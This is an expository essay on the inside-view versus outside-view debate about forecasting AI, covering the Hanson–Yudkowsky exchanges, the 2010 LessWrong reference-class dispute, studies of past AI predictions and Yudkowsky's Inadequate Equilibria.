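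Phaecrinon replies that Kahneman generalised over cases nearly as alike as flips of one coin, because much the same process delays every textbook, whereas sleep and death involve different processes. He asks why life should not be compared to a candle, which burns out and does not light again the next day. He sees no way for two people to settle a dispute over reference classes when each finds their own choice self-evident, but they can at least test claims about what happens inside the process.

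He also points to engineers, who had to pick one of the very few arrangements of metal and fuel that would land on the Moon before anyone had done it. They did so by calculating from the parts. Plato answers that people trust engineers' calculations because such calculations have often succeeded, so the outside view tells them when to trust the inside view. Phaecrinon treats this as an admission that the outside view has limits. But Plato's answer is a good one, since no similar record existed for anyone's calculations about AI.

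Yudkowsky gave the last word to Plato, who says that people who argue about internal causes may only be agreeing on something foolish. He adds that either of two conflicting outside views could still be more reliable than the best inside view. Testability is not enough to answer this objection, because a claim about how an AI will behave may be testable only after someone has built the AI, which is too late for a forecast.

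As a criticism of Hanson, the parody exaggerates. Farming and industry are more alike than sleep and death, since in both farming and industry people invent better ways to produce things, and a larger economy makes more inventions possible. Hanson objected in *Parsing The Parable* that he had never claimed his outside view was the only one or that it beat every inside view. He wrote that the two are "typically of roughly comparable value".

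Hanson granted that uncertainty makes an outside view less useful, because analysts can disagree over which cases to include and how to describe them. But uncertainty also weakens an inside view, because analysts have to choose which causes to put in a model and what values to give them. He saw no general rule that the inside view becomes relatively more useful as a subject becomes more obscure. This is a sound objection to any claim that the inside view is better by default, but it does not show that the two are equally useful, and he offered no evidence that they are.

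He had also become more cautious since *Beware the Inside View*. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's dialogue quoted that post's sweeping claim in favor of the outside view.

Yudkowsky continued on 22 June in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, arguing that two things can share one property without sharing any other. His example was neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units loosely modelled on brain cells. He mocked the idea that such a program would become intelligent because, like a brain, it was parallel, interconnected and complicated. Hanson commented that a similarity which looks superficial to one person may be a shared causal structure to someone who knows the right concepts, and that he had offered deeper causes for his growth pattern. Another reader worried that people who followed Yudkowsky's example might fall into bias, even if he could take an inside view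 without doing so.

A later reader wrote that the neural network example "has aged poorly". The most capable AI systems of 2026 are neural networks. Yudkowsky was right that resemblance to a brain guarantees nothing, and these systems also needed enormous amounts of computing power and data. Even so, someone who bet in 2008 on the method that most resembled the brain, the only known example of intelligence, would have done well.

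### The weak inside view

The argument resumed in November, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether AI would "foom", their word for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improving AI causes a rapid rise in ability. Their posts appear in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. By Hanson's account they agreed on a lot, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

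In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky sorted problems by how well people understand their causes. If every part of a problem is precisely predictable, a forecaster can calculate an outcome that nobody has seen, such as the path of the first Moon rocket. If there are many similar cases and planners tend to be optimistic, the outside view does better. If the situation is new and the causes behind past results have changed, the outside view fails too, and the best a forecaster can do is use what he called the weak inside view, which means picturing the causal process and drawing loose, qualitative conclusions where the evidence strongly favours one side.

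Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computing power over several decades. He was content to extend the trend from 2008 to 2015, because human engineers would still be designing the chips. He objected to extending it past the arrival of superintelligence, as Kurzweil did. He thought progress ought to speed up if the engineers were better-designed minds running a million times faster. He would not say by how much, or whether it would still follow an exponential curve, but he said he would be "downright indignant" if it slowed down.

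Yudkowsky would prefer causal reasoning to an extrapolated trend only if the reasoning reached a deeper causal level than the trend and the support for its conclusion was "sufficiently lopsided". The first requirement is easier to apply, because a forecaster can list what produced a trend and ask whether any of it is about to change. Lopsidedness is harder, since the person who judges it is usually the person who proposed the causal story. Yudkowsky admitted that his three-way division was partly an argument he had made up after reaching the conclusion. He also couldn't think of a past case in which the two methods had clashed, so the rule had no track record.

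One reader objected that engineers already used computers to design chips, and needed more of this help with each generation just to keep the same pace, because the remaining problems were harder. Faster thinkers speed progress up, while harder problems slow it down. A millionfold increase in thinking speed strongly supports Yudkowsky's position, but with a small increase it is unclear whether progress would speed up or slow down overall.

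The day after that post, Yudkowsky offered a more dramatic example. For billions of years the universe contained stars but nothing that copied itself. Then a molecule on Earth began copying itself, sometimes with errors, and evolution followed. Nobody taking the outside view and extrapolating from the stars could have foreseen this. Yudkowsky thought that only causal reasoning could have predicted it, but he admitted that he might have expected the molecule to fill its tidal pool and stop. His admission suggests that the inside view would probably have missed the break too.

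Yudkowsky had asked Hanson how surprised he would be if his series of growth modes did not continue. Hanson put the probability of that at between a quarter and a half, or "one or two bits of surprise". He was therefore 50% to 75% confident that the pattern would roughly hold. That was modest confidence for a forecast that critics were comparing to proofs of the immortality of the soul.

### Tools that improve tools

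Hanson's stronger argument was about who would gain from the next jump. He observed that the form of life now on Earth seems to have wiped out all others, while farming and industry spread with much less inequality between winners and losers. He attributed the change to information leaking more easily between competitors than it once did. On that record, it looked unlikely that one AI project would take over the world.

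Hanson then looked for a past case that resembled a foom. He described an imaginary company, UberTool, that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier and better than almost anyone. But Engelbart's team didn't become radically productive, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought this happened because tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community of users as well as a few key insights.

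Yudkowsky thought the comparison left out the most important difference, which he called recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability. Engelbart's mouse made its users somewhat faster at certain tasks but not smarter, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would change the mind doing the designing. He thought this difference also explained why human brains had taken over the world while Engelbart had not. Hanson used Engelbart well as a warning that synergy between tools is not enough, but this single case is weaker evidence about a system that can improve its own reasoning.

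Hanson and Yudkowsky came to describe their disagreement as one about abstractions, the general concepts a forecaster uses to decide which details matter. Hanson relied on concepts from the study of economic growth, which many people had applied to many events. He complained that Yudkowsky relied on concepts of his own, which had not been "proven over a history of applications to diverse events". In *Test Near, Apply Far*, another post in the debate, Hanson asked that new concepts be tested on familiar cases, where people can check the results, before anyone applied them to the distant future.

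In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky replied that grouping self-improving AI with farming and industry already relies on causal reasoning about what they have in common. Someone with a different causal picture will group things differently, he argued, and he wanted both sides to state theirs. In a comment on the February 2010 post *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson agreed that the inside and outside views lie on a continuum. He said the question was how well grounded each side's abstractions were, and that his case had never been only a projection from the last three jumps.

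Hanson's demand is reasonable, because there is little reason to trust a method that has never been right about anything checkable. Yudkowsky could have tried to meet it with past cases of inventions that sped up later inventing. But the record of growth economics comes entirely from economies run by humans, and the dispute was about what happens when humans no longer run them. Yudkowsky's concepts had passed hardly any tests, and the tests Hanson's had passed did not cover the case in question.

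### Using the record to test causal models

Yudkowsky's fullest answer was *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report that closes the debate book. Its central question comes from the objection about harder problems. If an AI makes itself better at thinking, how much further improvement does the extra ability produce? Yudkowsky called this the return on cognitive reinvestment.

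Suppose an AI makes itself 10% better at AI research, which lets it find another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The improvements add up to roughly 20% and stop. If the 10% leads instead to 11%, then 12.1%, and so on, progress accelerates until something else limits it. A small change in the ratio of each gain to the one before can make the difference between a modest improvement and an explosion. Past economic growth doesn't reveal that ratio, because human researchers with much the same brains produced all of it.

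Yudkowsky related this to the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a pattern that holds under one policy may break when the policy changes, because the behaviour that produced it changes too. For example, fifty years without a robbery doesn't show that a bank can safely dismiss its guards. For the same reason, Yudkowsky doubted that a growth trend would continue once the people behind it were replaced.

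Yudkowsky did use history, but to eliminate causal models. Human evolution is the clearest example. Natural selection did not become vastly more powerful over the last few million years, yet in that time our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size and their abilities rose enormously. If each further step in intelligence had required exponentially more selection than the one before, progress should have slowed drastically. Because it did not, Yudkowsky ruled out models in which the returns to better brains diminish that steeply, at least up to the human level. He wanted everyone in the dispute to write down their curve of returns and say which curves the evidence rules out.

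This is a better use of the record than either the parody or the bare extrapolation, since people on both sides can check it, but it leaves much open. What is hard for natural selection may be easy for engineers, or the reverse. The record may also make intelligence look easier to evolve than it is, because only a species that evolved it can study the question. The steps past the human level could be harder than those before it. Yudkowsky ended with a list of open questions and did not forecast when the Singularity would happen or how fast.

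Economists can treat Hanson's data in the same way. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Phase transitions and AGI* grants that simply extrapolating past growth gives only a weak reason to expect a transformation within a century, but thinks the data is mainly valuable as support for a causal model in which more people produce more ideas and more ideas support more people. Falling birth rates have weakened that loop, and AI that could replace workers would restore it. The forecast then depends on whether AI can replace workers, which the historical record can't settle.

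### The forecasts in 2026

Hanson's jump could still arrive within the century, and eighteen years is too short to judge that. His six-year doubling time is easier to check. In the blended formula, the economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the old and new modes' rates, with equal weights at the crossover in 2020. Farming's 909-year doubling is about 0.08% growth a year, and industry's 6.3-year doubling is about 11%. World output should therefore have been growing by about 5.5% a year around 2020, and slightly faster since. It has actually grown by roughly 3% a year since 2010, and it shrank in 2020 because of the pandemic. Even with the crossover moved to 2060, the formula gives about 4.6% for 2026.

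This counts against the six-year base and the one-to-two-week estimate that depends on it. At 3% a year, output doubles about every 23 years, and speed-ups as large as those that came with hunting and farming would then imply a next doubling time of five to eight weeks. That is still unlike anything in history, so the prediction of very fast growth holds up better than the predicted date. Six more doublings from 2008 at this pace would take until almost 2150, compared with Hanson's 2075.

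Other work casts doubt on steady exponential growth in the industrial era. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found that growth over the last half-century had fallen far behind the long-term trend. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon's *Is Growth Additive?* (2026) studied total factor productivity, the part of output that more labour and capital don't explain. It found strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity rises by similar amounts each year rather than by similar percentages. If productivity rises by 2 points a year, it grows by 2% when it stands at 100 but by only 1% when it reaches 200. If that is right, Hanson's industrial mode has no fixed doubling time to divide. But the finding concerns only productivity and doesn't rule out a jump to a new kind of growth.

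Hanson also guessed in 2008 that brain emulation would take two to six decades, arriving between 2028 and 2068. Nobody has emulated a human brain. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. A wiring diagram does not show how each cell turns its inputs into outputs, the part Hanson expected to take longest.

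Companies built the most capable AI systems by training large neural networks on data, a route that neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had favoured. Hanson expected emulations first, partly because he accepted the opinion of veteran AI researchers that directly programmed AI was many decades away. Yudkowsky expected programmers to build AI using insights about how minds work. Progress so far has looked more like Hanson's picture in one respect, as several companies have built systems of similar ability over several years and none has gained a large lead. Yudkowsky's scenario, however, begins only once AI can take over the research that improves it.

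By 2026 that has happened only in part. AI systems do much of the programming at the companies that develop them, but people still direct the research. The share of the work done by AI is a poor measure of how much research speeds up. Suppose AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast as people did, and people do the remaining 20% at the old speed. A project then takes 28% as long as before, so research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the AI's share took no time at all, research would go only five times as fast. The millionfold speed-up in Yudkowsky's example requires that no slow human step remain.

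Faster research must also more than make up for the growing difficulty of the problems to produce the accelerating rounds of improvement he described. AI companies have been spending far more on chips and staff, which would speed up progress even without any feedback from AI to its own development. Anyone who attributes a faster pace to that feedback has to separate out the effect of the spending.

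## The 2010 LessWrong dispute over which past cases AI resembles

In November 2009, a pseudonymous LessWrong contributor called taw applied the outside view to public controversies. taw began from Hanson's point that mainstream scientists are usually right and the contrarians who oppose them usually wrong. If so, anyone who can tell which side is the mainstream can make a good guess at who is right without studying the dispute.

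taw's test case was climate change. Someone who counts climate researchers as mainstream scientists should believe them. taw also tried counting them as researchers in a heavily politicised field, which made them far more likely to be wrong, and as scientists who predict doom, which made them almost certainly wrong. Commenters disputed several of the examples behind those last two judgments, but taw's worry didn't depend on them. With enough thought, taw wrote, a person could find a class to support any conclusion. The method looked safe only where everyone agrees on the class in advance, as planners of public works can.

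In the comments, Yudkowsky called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis" because each side keeps putting the case back into its own class. His rule was to stop comparing and look at the causes inside the thing itself. One reader objected that this often takes too much work, since a sixteen-year-old in a classroom can't count the protons in an atom of gold and has to decide whom to believe.

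Another reader pointed out that a bear is a land mammal, and most land mammals are harmless, but a bear is also a large predator. A third suggested looking only at cases in both classes. That works for the bear, because people know a lot about large predatory land mammals. It fails for AI, as it did for Roth and Tolbert's Alfred, because no past case belongs to all the classes that AI might belong to.

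### Beliefs in a coming new world

Early in 2010, taw returned to the subject with much more confidence. Many people on LessWrong thought the Singularity was likely, and many saw some hope in cryonics, the freezing of dead people so that future medicine might revive them. taw put the Singularity in the class of beliefs in a coming new world, good or evil, and cryonics in the class of things that promise eternal life. taw said both classes were huge and had a success rate of 0%. According to taw, readers could accept that conclusion, find a class in which these things were likely, or explain when the outside view fails. taw doubted that anyone would find such a class.

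Readers offered counterexamples. Heart transplants and resuscitation had saved people whom earlier doctors would have given up for dead, and farming and the Industrial Revolution had each brought a new world. Yudkowsky put taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, and gave that class a success rate of zero too. He meant this as a joke about the method, but another reader answered it seriously. The reader argued that someone can deny the Singularity without believing that nothing will change, because some great surprise may be nearly certain even though each particular surprise is improbable.

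taw's zero also needs more care. Suppose that 5% of such predictions come true in the long run. Sixty unrelated predictions would still all fail about one time in twenty, so it takes more than sixty failures to count strongly against someone who claims a 5% chance. One commenter, who gave cryonics roughly that chance, asked for a proper dataset of old forecasts before anyone told him he had ignored the outside view. taw had an impression of the record but no list. People have certainly made more than sixty prophecies of a new world, but most of them were religious, and their failure says little about a forecast that rests on engineering.

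The list would also show no correct predictions of human extinction, however great the danger was, because nobody would survive to record one. taw had noticed this in November and answered reasonably that scientists' predictions of doom had failed by a wide margin. A world that had escaped only by luck would have seen many near misses. This answer works for famine, which people can see coming, but not for a danger that gives little warning.

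Another contributor soon defended taw's approach with better arguments. The students in the homework studies were forecasting when they would finish academic projects, and building an AI is also a research project, only larger. The defender also thought a superficial resemblance is harder to fake than a long chain of reasoning. As for the worry that taw's method ruled out all change, a forecaster can doubt each new technology and still expect some to arrive. If ten unrelated technologies each have a 10% chance of arriving, the chance that at least one arrives is about 65%.

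The same post invited readers to look up what AI researchers, including Yudkowsky, had forecast about their own projects. Yudkowsky disowned what he had believed in 1998. He also complained that the defender had lumped people who predict AI within ten years together with people who predict it at some unknown time.

He had a point, because a late project is evidence about predicted dates, and most of Buehler's thesis students did finish, only later than they had predicted. But some late projects never finish, as Fox's curriculum teams show, and the defender replied that nobody can ever prove an undated prediction wrong. A forecaster who gives no date avoids the bad record of dated forecasts, but also can't cite a good record as support.

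### What the homework data allow

Yudkowsky replied in full in February, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. "Conversation-halter" is his term for an argument that signals that the debate should stop and that anyone who continues it will look bad. He accepted that stopping is sometimes right, for instance when replicated experiments have settled the question. To judge whether it was right here, he asked what the evidence was and what followed from it, first for homework and then for AI.

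Yudkowsky imagined nearly 300 records of students who plan to finish their homework eight to ten days before the deadline and finish it one or two days before. In many of the cases, picturing the details has made them more optimistic. A new student planned to finish the last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early, finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early, and now plans to finish the next one eight days early. Yudkowsky would predict one day, and if the student explained why this time was different, he would offer a bet.

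The records justify both the forecast and ignoring the student's explanation, since they show that such explanations make forecasts worse. Yudkowsky compared the situation to drawing balls from a barrel, where someone who has drawn many similar balls knows a lot about the next one. The new assignment is as similar to the past ones as they are to each other, and much the same habits delay them all, so the forecaster can reasonably rely on the records alone.

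For AI, the past cases are Hanson's growth modes of animal brains, hunters, farmers and industry. Yudkowsky found Hanson's forecast from them interesting but unconvincing, because the cases were so different. He objected more strongly to Hanson's further claim that arguments about how an AI might improve itself would only make the forecast worse. That claim needs evidence that people who made such arguments did badly, and the growth figures contain no such evidence. The only evidence for it came from predictions about homework and Christmas shopping. This is the best point in Yudkowsky's essay, and nobody in the comments refuted it.

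One commenter worked out more exactly when it is safe to rely on the reference class alone. Let q be the chance that the new case works in the same way as the cases in the class, and let p be the chance that its particular circumstances are ordinary. The forecast from the class then holds with probability p × q, and the class provides no information about the remaining probability. For homework, p and q might be 0.98 and 0.97, so the class covers about 95%. For someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that self-improving AI works like farming and industry, and who sets p at 0.9, it covers only 36%.

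By the commenter's reasoning, a forecaster should stop investigating only if the uncovered part is small and further study couldn't improve the estimates of p and q. Neither condition holds for AI, and studying how such a system would work is the obvious way to improve q. This supports Yudkowsky against anyone who wants to end the inquiry, but it does not show that his causal reasoning gives good answers for the uncovered part.

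### Three classes and three forecasts

Yudkowsky then played reference class tennis himself, grouping self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human designers as changes in the process that produces complicated things. He concluded from this class that people who expect the future to continue much as before end up looking far too conservative.

| Chosen by | Reference class | Past cases | What it implies for AI |
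|---|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs in a coming new world | Failed prophecies | No transformation |
| Hanson | Jumps in the rate of growth | Animal brains, hunters, farming, industry | The whole economy speeds up |
| Yudkowsky | Changes in what does the designing | Origin of life, human design | A break far larger than past trends suggest |

Yudkowsky wrote that whatever happens with AI, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled the class of past cases they had chosen. If one AI takes off by itself, they can compare it to the origin of life. If the economy accelerates, they can compare it to the start of farming, and if nothing happens, to the prophecies of Daniel. He preferred to drop the analogies and use causal reasoning to make weak, vague predictions.

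His argument shows that resemblance can't tell us in advance which of these classes fits AI. A forecaster could still give each class some weight, so that taw's prophecies lower the probability of any transformation and Hanson's jumps raise it. But the natural way to choose the weights is to ask what caused the earlier cases and whether the same causes apply to AI. Vague causal predictions also have an undeserved advantage, because they are hard to prove wrong.

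One reader asked why Yudkowsky's institute existed if he could say only that some AI would "eventually" take off. He replied that his probability for the arrival date peaked 20 to 40 years ahead, with a long tail after that. Another reader asked whether he hadn't disavowed such figures. In 2005 he had told Hanson that nobody could put a number on the date. His 2010 estimate was more modest than naming a single year, but he didn't say what method had produced it.

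### Hanson's protest

Hanson thought *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* treated him unfairly. He wrote in the comments that he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments and had never tried to halt the discussion. He also described a continuum between the two views. Toward the outside end, people use surface features that have proved useful in many cases, and toward the inside end they use features of a thing's internal workings, which require longer chains of inference. For example, a project being a railway is a surface feature, while its tunnel passing through wet clay is an internal one, and it takes several more steps to infer a delay from the clay.

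Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually halt discussions, but he thought Hanson's June 2008 post had done so and that taw had done it more blatantly. In that post, Hanson wrote that people take the inside view partly to show off what they know, and that readers should expect to hear "excuses" for treating the next jump as an exception. Yudkowsky asked what anyone was supposed to do once Hanson had said that his own concepts were closer to the surface, and whether Hanson thought he simply won at that point. He wanted both sides to list the past events without labels and ask how much they could learn about AI from each one. He thought they could learn very little from agriculture when it was described that way.

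Another commenter thought Hanson had only predicted that an argument would probably be weak, which is different from forbidding it. Hanson said he had warned against relying too much on the inside view, not against exploring it. Yudkowsky answered that letting people discuss his arguments hardly helps if they lose prestige for relying on them.

Hanson was right to reject the charge, since he had debated Yudkowsky for weeks in late 2008. But Yudkowsky was right about that passage, because a bad motive for raising an objection is no evidence that the objection is false. Hanson's warning would apply equally to a good reason for thinking the next jump will be different. The charge fits taw better, because although taw invited people to propose other reference classes, the method left no room for arguments about how AI works.

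In a side dispute about aliens, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about which reference class was obvious. Hanson had criticised people who assume that any aliens advanced enough to harm humanity will be peaceful. He thought the obvious outside view was the record of earlier contacts. Yudkowsky asked why it wasn't instead the trend of contacts growing more peaceful as technology advances, which would predict extremely peaceful aliens. He added that Hanson used much the same reasoning to predict that AIs would trade with people.

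Other commenters asked how widely the experiments on optimism applied. One argued that an ideal reasoner would use all the evidence, so anyone who wants to discard some must show that human bias is at work in the case at hand. Others replied that both views leave something out, and that an ideal reasoner would not need a burden of proof. Another commenter cited Tetlock's finding that simple statistical models generally predicted politics and foreign affairs better than experts did, and that experts with one big theory did particularly badly. This commenter thought Yudkowsky was caricaturing the outside view by concentrating on homework.

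That criticism is fair, because world politics is much messier than homework. Yudkowsky hadn't read Tetlock's book and suspected that the models were built after the events. Even if they weren't, it is a large extrapolation from political forecasts, which come in large numbers, to a machine that nobody has built.

One commenter suggested collecting past disagreements in which one side argued from a loose historical resemblance, and counting how often that side was right. Yudkowsky expected the count to show that the more a new case differs from the old ones, the worse the outside view does compared with weak causal predictions. But he saw that supporters of the outside view could cheat by finding a class that fitted any successful forecast afterwards, and that opponents could cheat by picking out the one person in a crowd who had guessed right. Famous disputes would also include too many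 surprises, because people forget the arguments whose answers were obvious. He wanted both sides to write down what they expected before anyone looked. This was a better test than anything Hanson or Yudkowsky had proposed in 2005, but nobody in the discussion offered to carry it out.

### The record of AI predictions

The database that Wang and Potter compiled for the Singularity Institute is the closest thing to the list taw lacked. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) found in *How We're Predicting AI* that 15 of its 95 predicted dates had already passed without human-level AI, so the success rate by taw's method was zero.

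Those 15 failures are much weaker evidence than 15 failed predictions of different events, because a single event can make many predictions wrong. If one train is late, all 15 passengers who promised to be home by six are wrong.

In one group of 62 predictions, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. The failed predictions showed a similar pattern. If people in the 1960s and the 2000s both tended to say about twenty years, they were probably not basing the date on the state of the technology. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the saying that people predict AI just in time to save themselves from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the data did not support the saying.

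The best-known result of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts and non-experts make the same predictions, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached their prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible answer. Several people, including Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong recalculated the figures for four groups. In the table, "AGI researchers" are people trying to build AI with general, human-like abilities.

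| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but the groups' predictions look different, and every group except the "others" favoured dates 10 to 25 years away. AGI researchers may expect AI sooner because they know more, or because optimists are more likely to choose the work. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) leans toward the second explanation and estimates that this selection effect makes the median predicted date around two decades earlier. People who volunteer a prediction in public also tend to give earlier dates than survey respondents, by less than a decade.

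This weakens the familiar story that AI researchers have always promised too much. AI Impacts (2015) found that all six pre-1980 predictions in the database gave shorter times than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. But a 1970s survey of about ten times as many people suggests that most computer scientists then did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right. Armstrong and Sotala had entered the whole survey as one prediction. So part of the bad record that taw's defender cited reflects who chose to speak in public.

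### Two old forecasts with known results

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined the 1955 Dartmouth College proposal. Four scientists with strong records in mathematics or computing proposed that ten people spend two months the next summer studying how to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems. Armstrong and colleagues think the four were implicitly taking an outside view, because they had often solved hard problems with simple formal models and these problems seemed similar.

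Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, compared AI's prospects with a different reference class, the field's own short history, in which early successes had led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He expected the optimism of 1965 to fade too, and it did. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that by any reasonable measure available at the time, the Dartmouth group should have been more reliable than Dreyfus.

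Anyone who judged this game of reference class tennis by the players' credentials would have picked the wrong winner. But Dreyfus also claimed that computers could not deal with the ambiguity of human language, which language models now handle routinely. Someone who kept predicting disappointment on that question would have been right for about half a century and then badly wrong.

Armstrong and colleagues also devised a test for outside views like Hanson's. They asked whether the pattern would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. Climate or geography could have delayed farming, the ancient Greeks might have begun a slower industrial revolution, and Europe might have industrialized later if it had had little coal. If the jumps could easily have come at other times and speeds, their spacing is a poor guide to the next one. The test helps to show where people disagree, but it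 can't settle the disagreement neutrally, because judging what could have happened requires a causal theory of history.

### Asking the same experts two questions

*Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace 2015) describes how the conflict appears within expert opinion. Researchers surveyed on when human-level AI would arrive typically said in 30 or 40 years. But when Hanson asked researchers how far their own subfields had come in the past twenty years, most said 5% or 10% of the way to human level, with little sign of acceleration. At that pace, the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

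Grace suggested that the first question might lead people to take the inside view and the second the outside view, in which case the longer estimate would be more trustworthy. She also listed other explanations. Hanson had asked only a few people, in conversation, and their answers agreed with his own opinions. Researchers might have good reasons to expect faster progress, or might find both questions impossible to answer. She proposed trying both kinds of question on nearer events to see which gave better forecasts.

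The second question is less of an outside view than it looks. A student can recall finishing an essay one day before the deadline, but a researcher who says that a field has covered 5% of the distance to human-level AI has to estimate how far away human-level AI is, which is most of what the first question asks.

Eleven years later, the extrapolation looks much worse than the direct answer. At the pace Hanson's researchers described, AI should have covered another 3% to 6% of the distance since 2015. Instead it went from programs that mostly did one narrow task each to systems that hold conversations, write software and solve advanced mathematical problems. The direct answer of 30 or 40 years implies a date of roughly 2045 to 2055, so it is too early to judge. The extrapolation failed because the pace changed, which is how Yudkowsky expected trends to fail. But most of the change came from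 more computing power, more data and better training methods rather than from an AI that redesigned itself.

### Hansonians and Yudkowskians

During the argument under taw's second post, one commenter wrote that trust in outside views seemed to be the main factional division on the site, with "Hansonians" trusting them more and "Yudkowskians" trusting them less. The commenter shared another reader's impression that most of the community sided with Yudkowsky, and expected this to be especially true of its high-status members, but thought it might be worth running a survey, which nobody had done.

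The votes on taw's post don't settle it either. The post scored well enough that one reader asked why so many people had upvoted it. Another suspected that some of the upvoters, including people who agreed with Yudkowsky, enjoyed seeing someone challenge him.

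## Inadequate Equilibria and the case against relying on the outside view, 2017

By 2017 Yudkowsky thought the outside view was doing harm far beyond forecasts about AI. He kept meeting people who took it as a reason to expect little of their own companies, or to avoid having theories at all. He answered them in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a short book about when people can expect to do something unusually well and when they can know better than the experts in charge. He published it through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. On 28 October he posted the first chapter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people looking for the most cost-effective ways to help others, and the rest followed within weeks.

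### Why some mistakes last

Someone who sees a $20 bill on a quiet street should pick it up, but if the bill has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station in New York, they should suspect that it is fake or glued down, because so many people could have taken it. Yudkowsky thinks share prices are like the bill in the station. If a big company's shares were so obviously too cheap that an amateur could tell, professionals with more data and money could tell too, and their buying would already have raised the price. He therefore defers completely to the market on short-term share prices.

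Yudkowsky's example of the opposite case is the Bank of Japan. In a draft of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he had written that Japan was a poor guide to growth in rich countries because its central bank created far too little money. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the book's first chapter, he recalls a friend, whom he calls John, asking how he could possibly know this. John listed other explanations for Japan's slump, such as an ageing population and heavy regulation. John also had a record of catching Yudkowsky's mistakes, and once won money by betting that AI would improve faster on certain measures than Yudkowsky expected.

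Yudkowsky defends his view by pointing to incentives. The Bank's governors earn no bonus when the economy grows. Investors who see the error have no power to change the policy, and they can't profit because Japanese share prices already reflect it. Less than a month after the exchange with John, the Bank got a new governor and began to create money on a huge scale. Yudkowsky reports that output, which had been falling, then grew by 2.3%.

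That growth is weaker evidence than it looks. The government increased its own spending in the same year, and growth fell back in 2014 after it raised the sales tax. Yudkowsky himself calls the example cherry-picked. He also later found that Nobel laureates had criticised the Bank on the same grounds, so he had picked a side in a dispute among economists, which he considers far easier than making an original discovery in a healthy field.

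He gives two other reasons why bad practices survive. Sometimes the people who decide can't tell good information from bad. American hospitals kept feeding some newborns intravenously with the wrong mix of fats, partly because few parents could tell the doctors who were right from everyone else raising an alarm. In other cases a change works only if many people make it together, as when everyone dislikes Facebook but stays because their friends are there.

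Yudkowsky also had a success of his own with his wife's severe winter depression. The light boxes that doctors recommended had not helped her, but she recovered after he rigged up much brighter lights. One recovery with no comparison is weak evidence that the lights worked. But the experiment was cheap, so he did not need to be sure it would work before trying it.

By studying incentives, an outsider can learn that a mistake would survive if somebody made it, but not whether anybody has. To find that out, the outsider still has to judge the argument about money, fats or lights. Yudkowsky warns that a sloppy reader will see broken institutions everywhere, whether or not they exist.

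### Modest epistemology

Yudkowsky used the term "modest epistemology" for the view that people should rarely trust their own reasoning over experts, averages or base rates. His extreme example is Hal Finney, who had followed the 2005 exchange on extropy-chat. Finney had come to believe that on most issues the average opinion of humanity would be a better guide than his own judgment, so he deferred to the majority unless he had strong reasons not to.

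This majoritarianism has a statistical basis. Suppose a hundred people guess a quantity, and each is typically off by 10, too high or too low, independently of the others. Their average will typically be off by about 1. But if they have all read the same misleading article, and it raised every guess by 5, the average will be about 5 too high. Finney's default therefore works well only when people's errors don't have a common cause.

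Others adopted modesty because people judge their own abilities unreliably. In the study that gave the Dunning–Kruger effect its name, people who scored in the bottom half of a test guessed that they had beaten about 60% of the others, and people in the top half guessed about 70%. The groups' real positions differed by far more than ten points, so feeling competent is only weak evidence of being competent. The head of one charity-minded organisation told Yudkowsky that he expected to be below average at half of all things, and wrong about half of the questions on which experts disagree.

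Here people apply the outside view to their own judgment. The reference class is everyone who feels equally sure, and the base rate is how often they are right. Kahneman had applied the method to textbooks and building projects, where someone could count the outcomes, but nobody has a comparable list of every occasion on which a person felt sure.

Yudkowsky objects that modesty makes people throw away evidence. He has read the research on bias and practised correcting for it, but he thinks a modest person would have him reduce this to "I use a method I think is good", which any crank could also say. He states the modest principle as Rule M: when people in a broad class usually believe they are more reliable than the rest of it, and are usually wrong, each should assume the class's average reliability and ignore whatever is particular to their own case.

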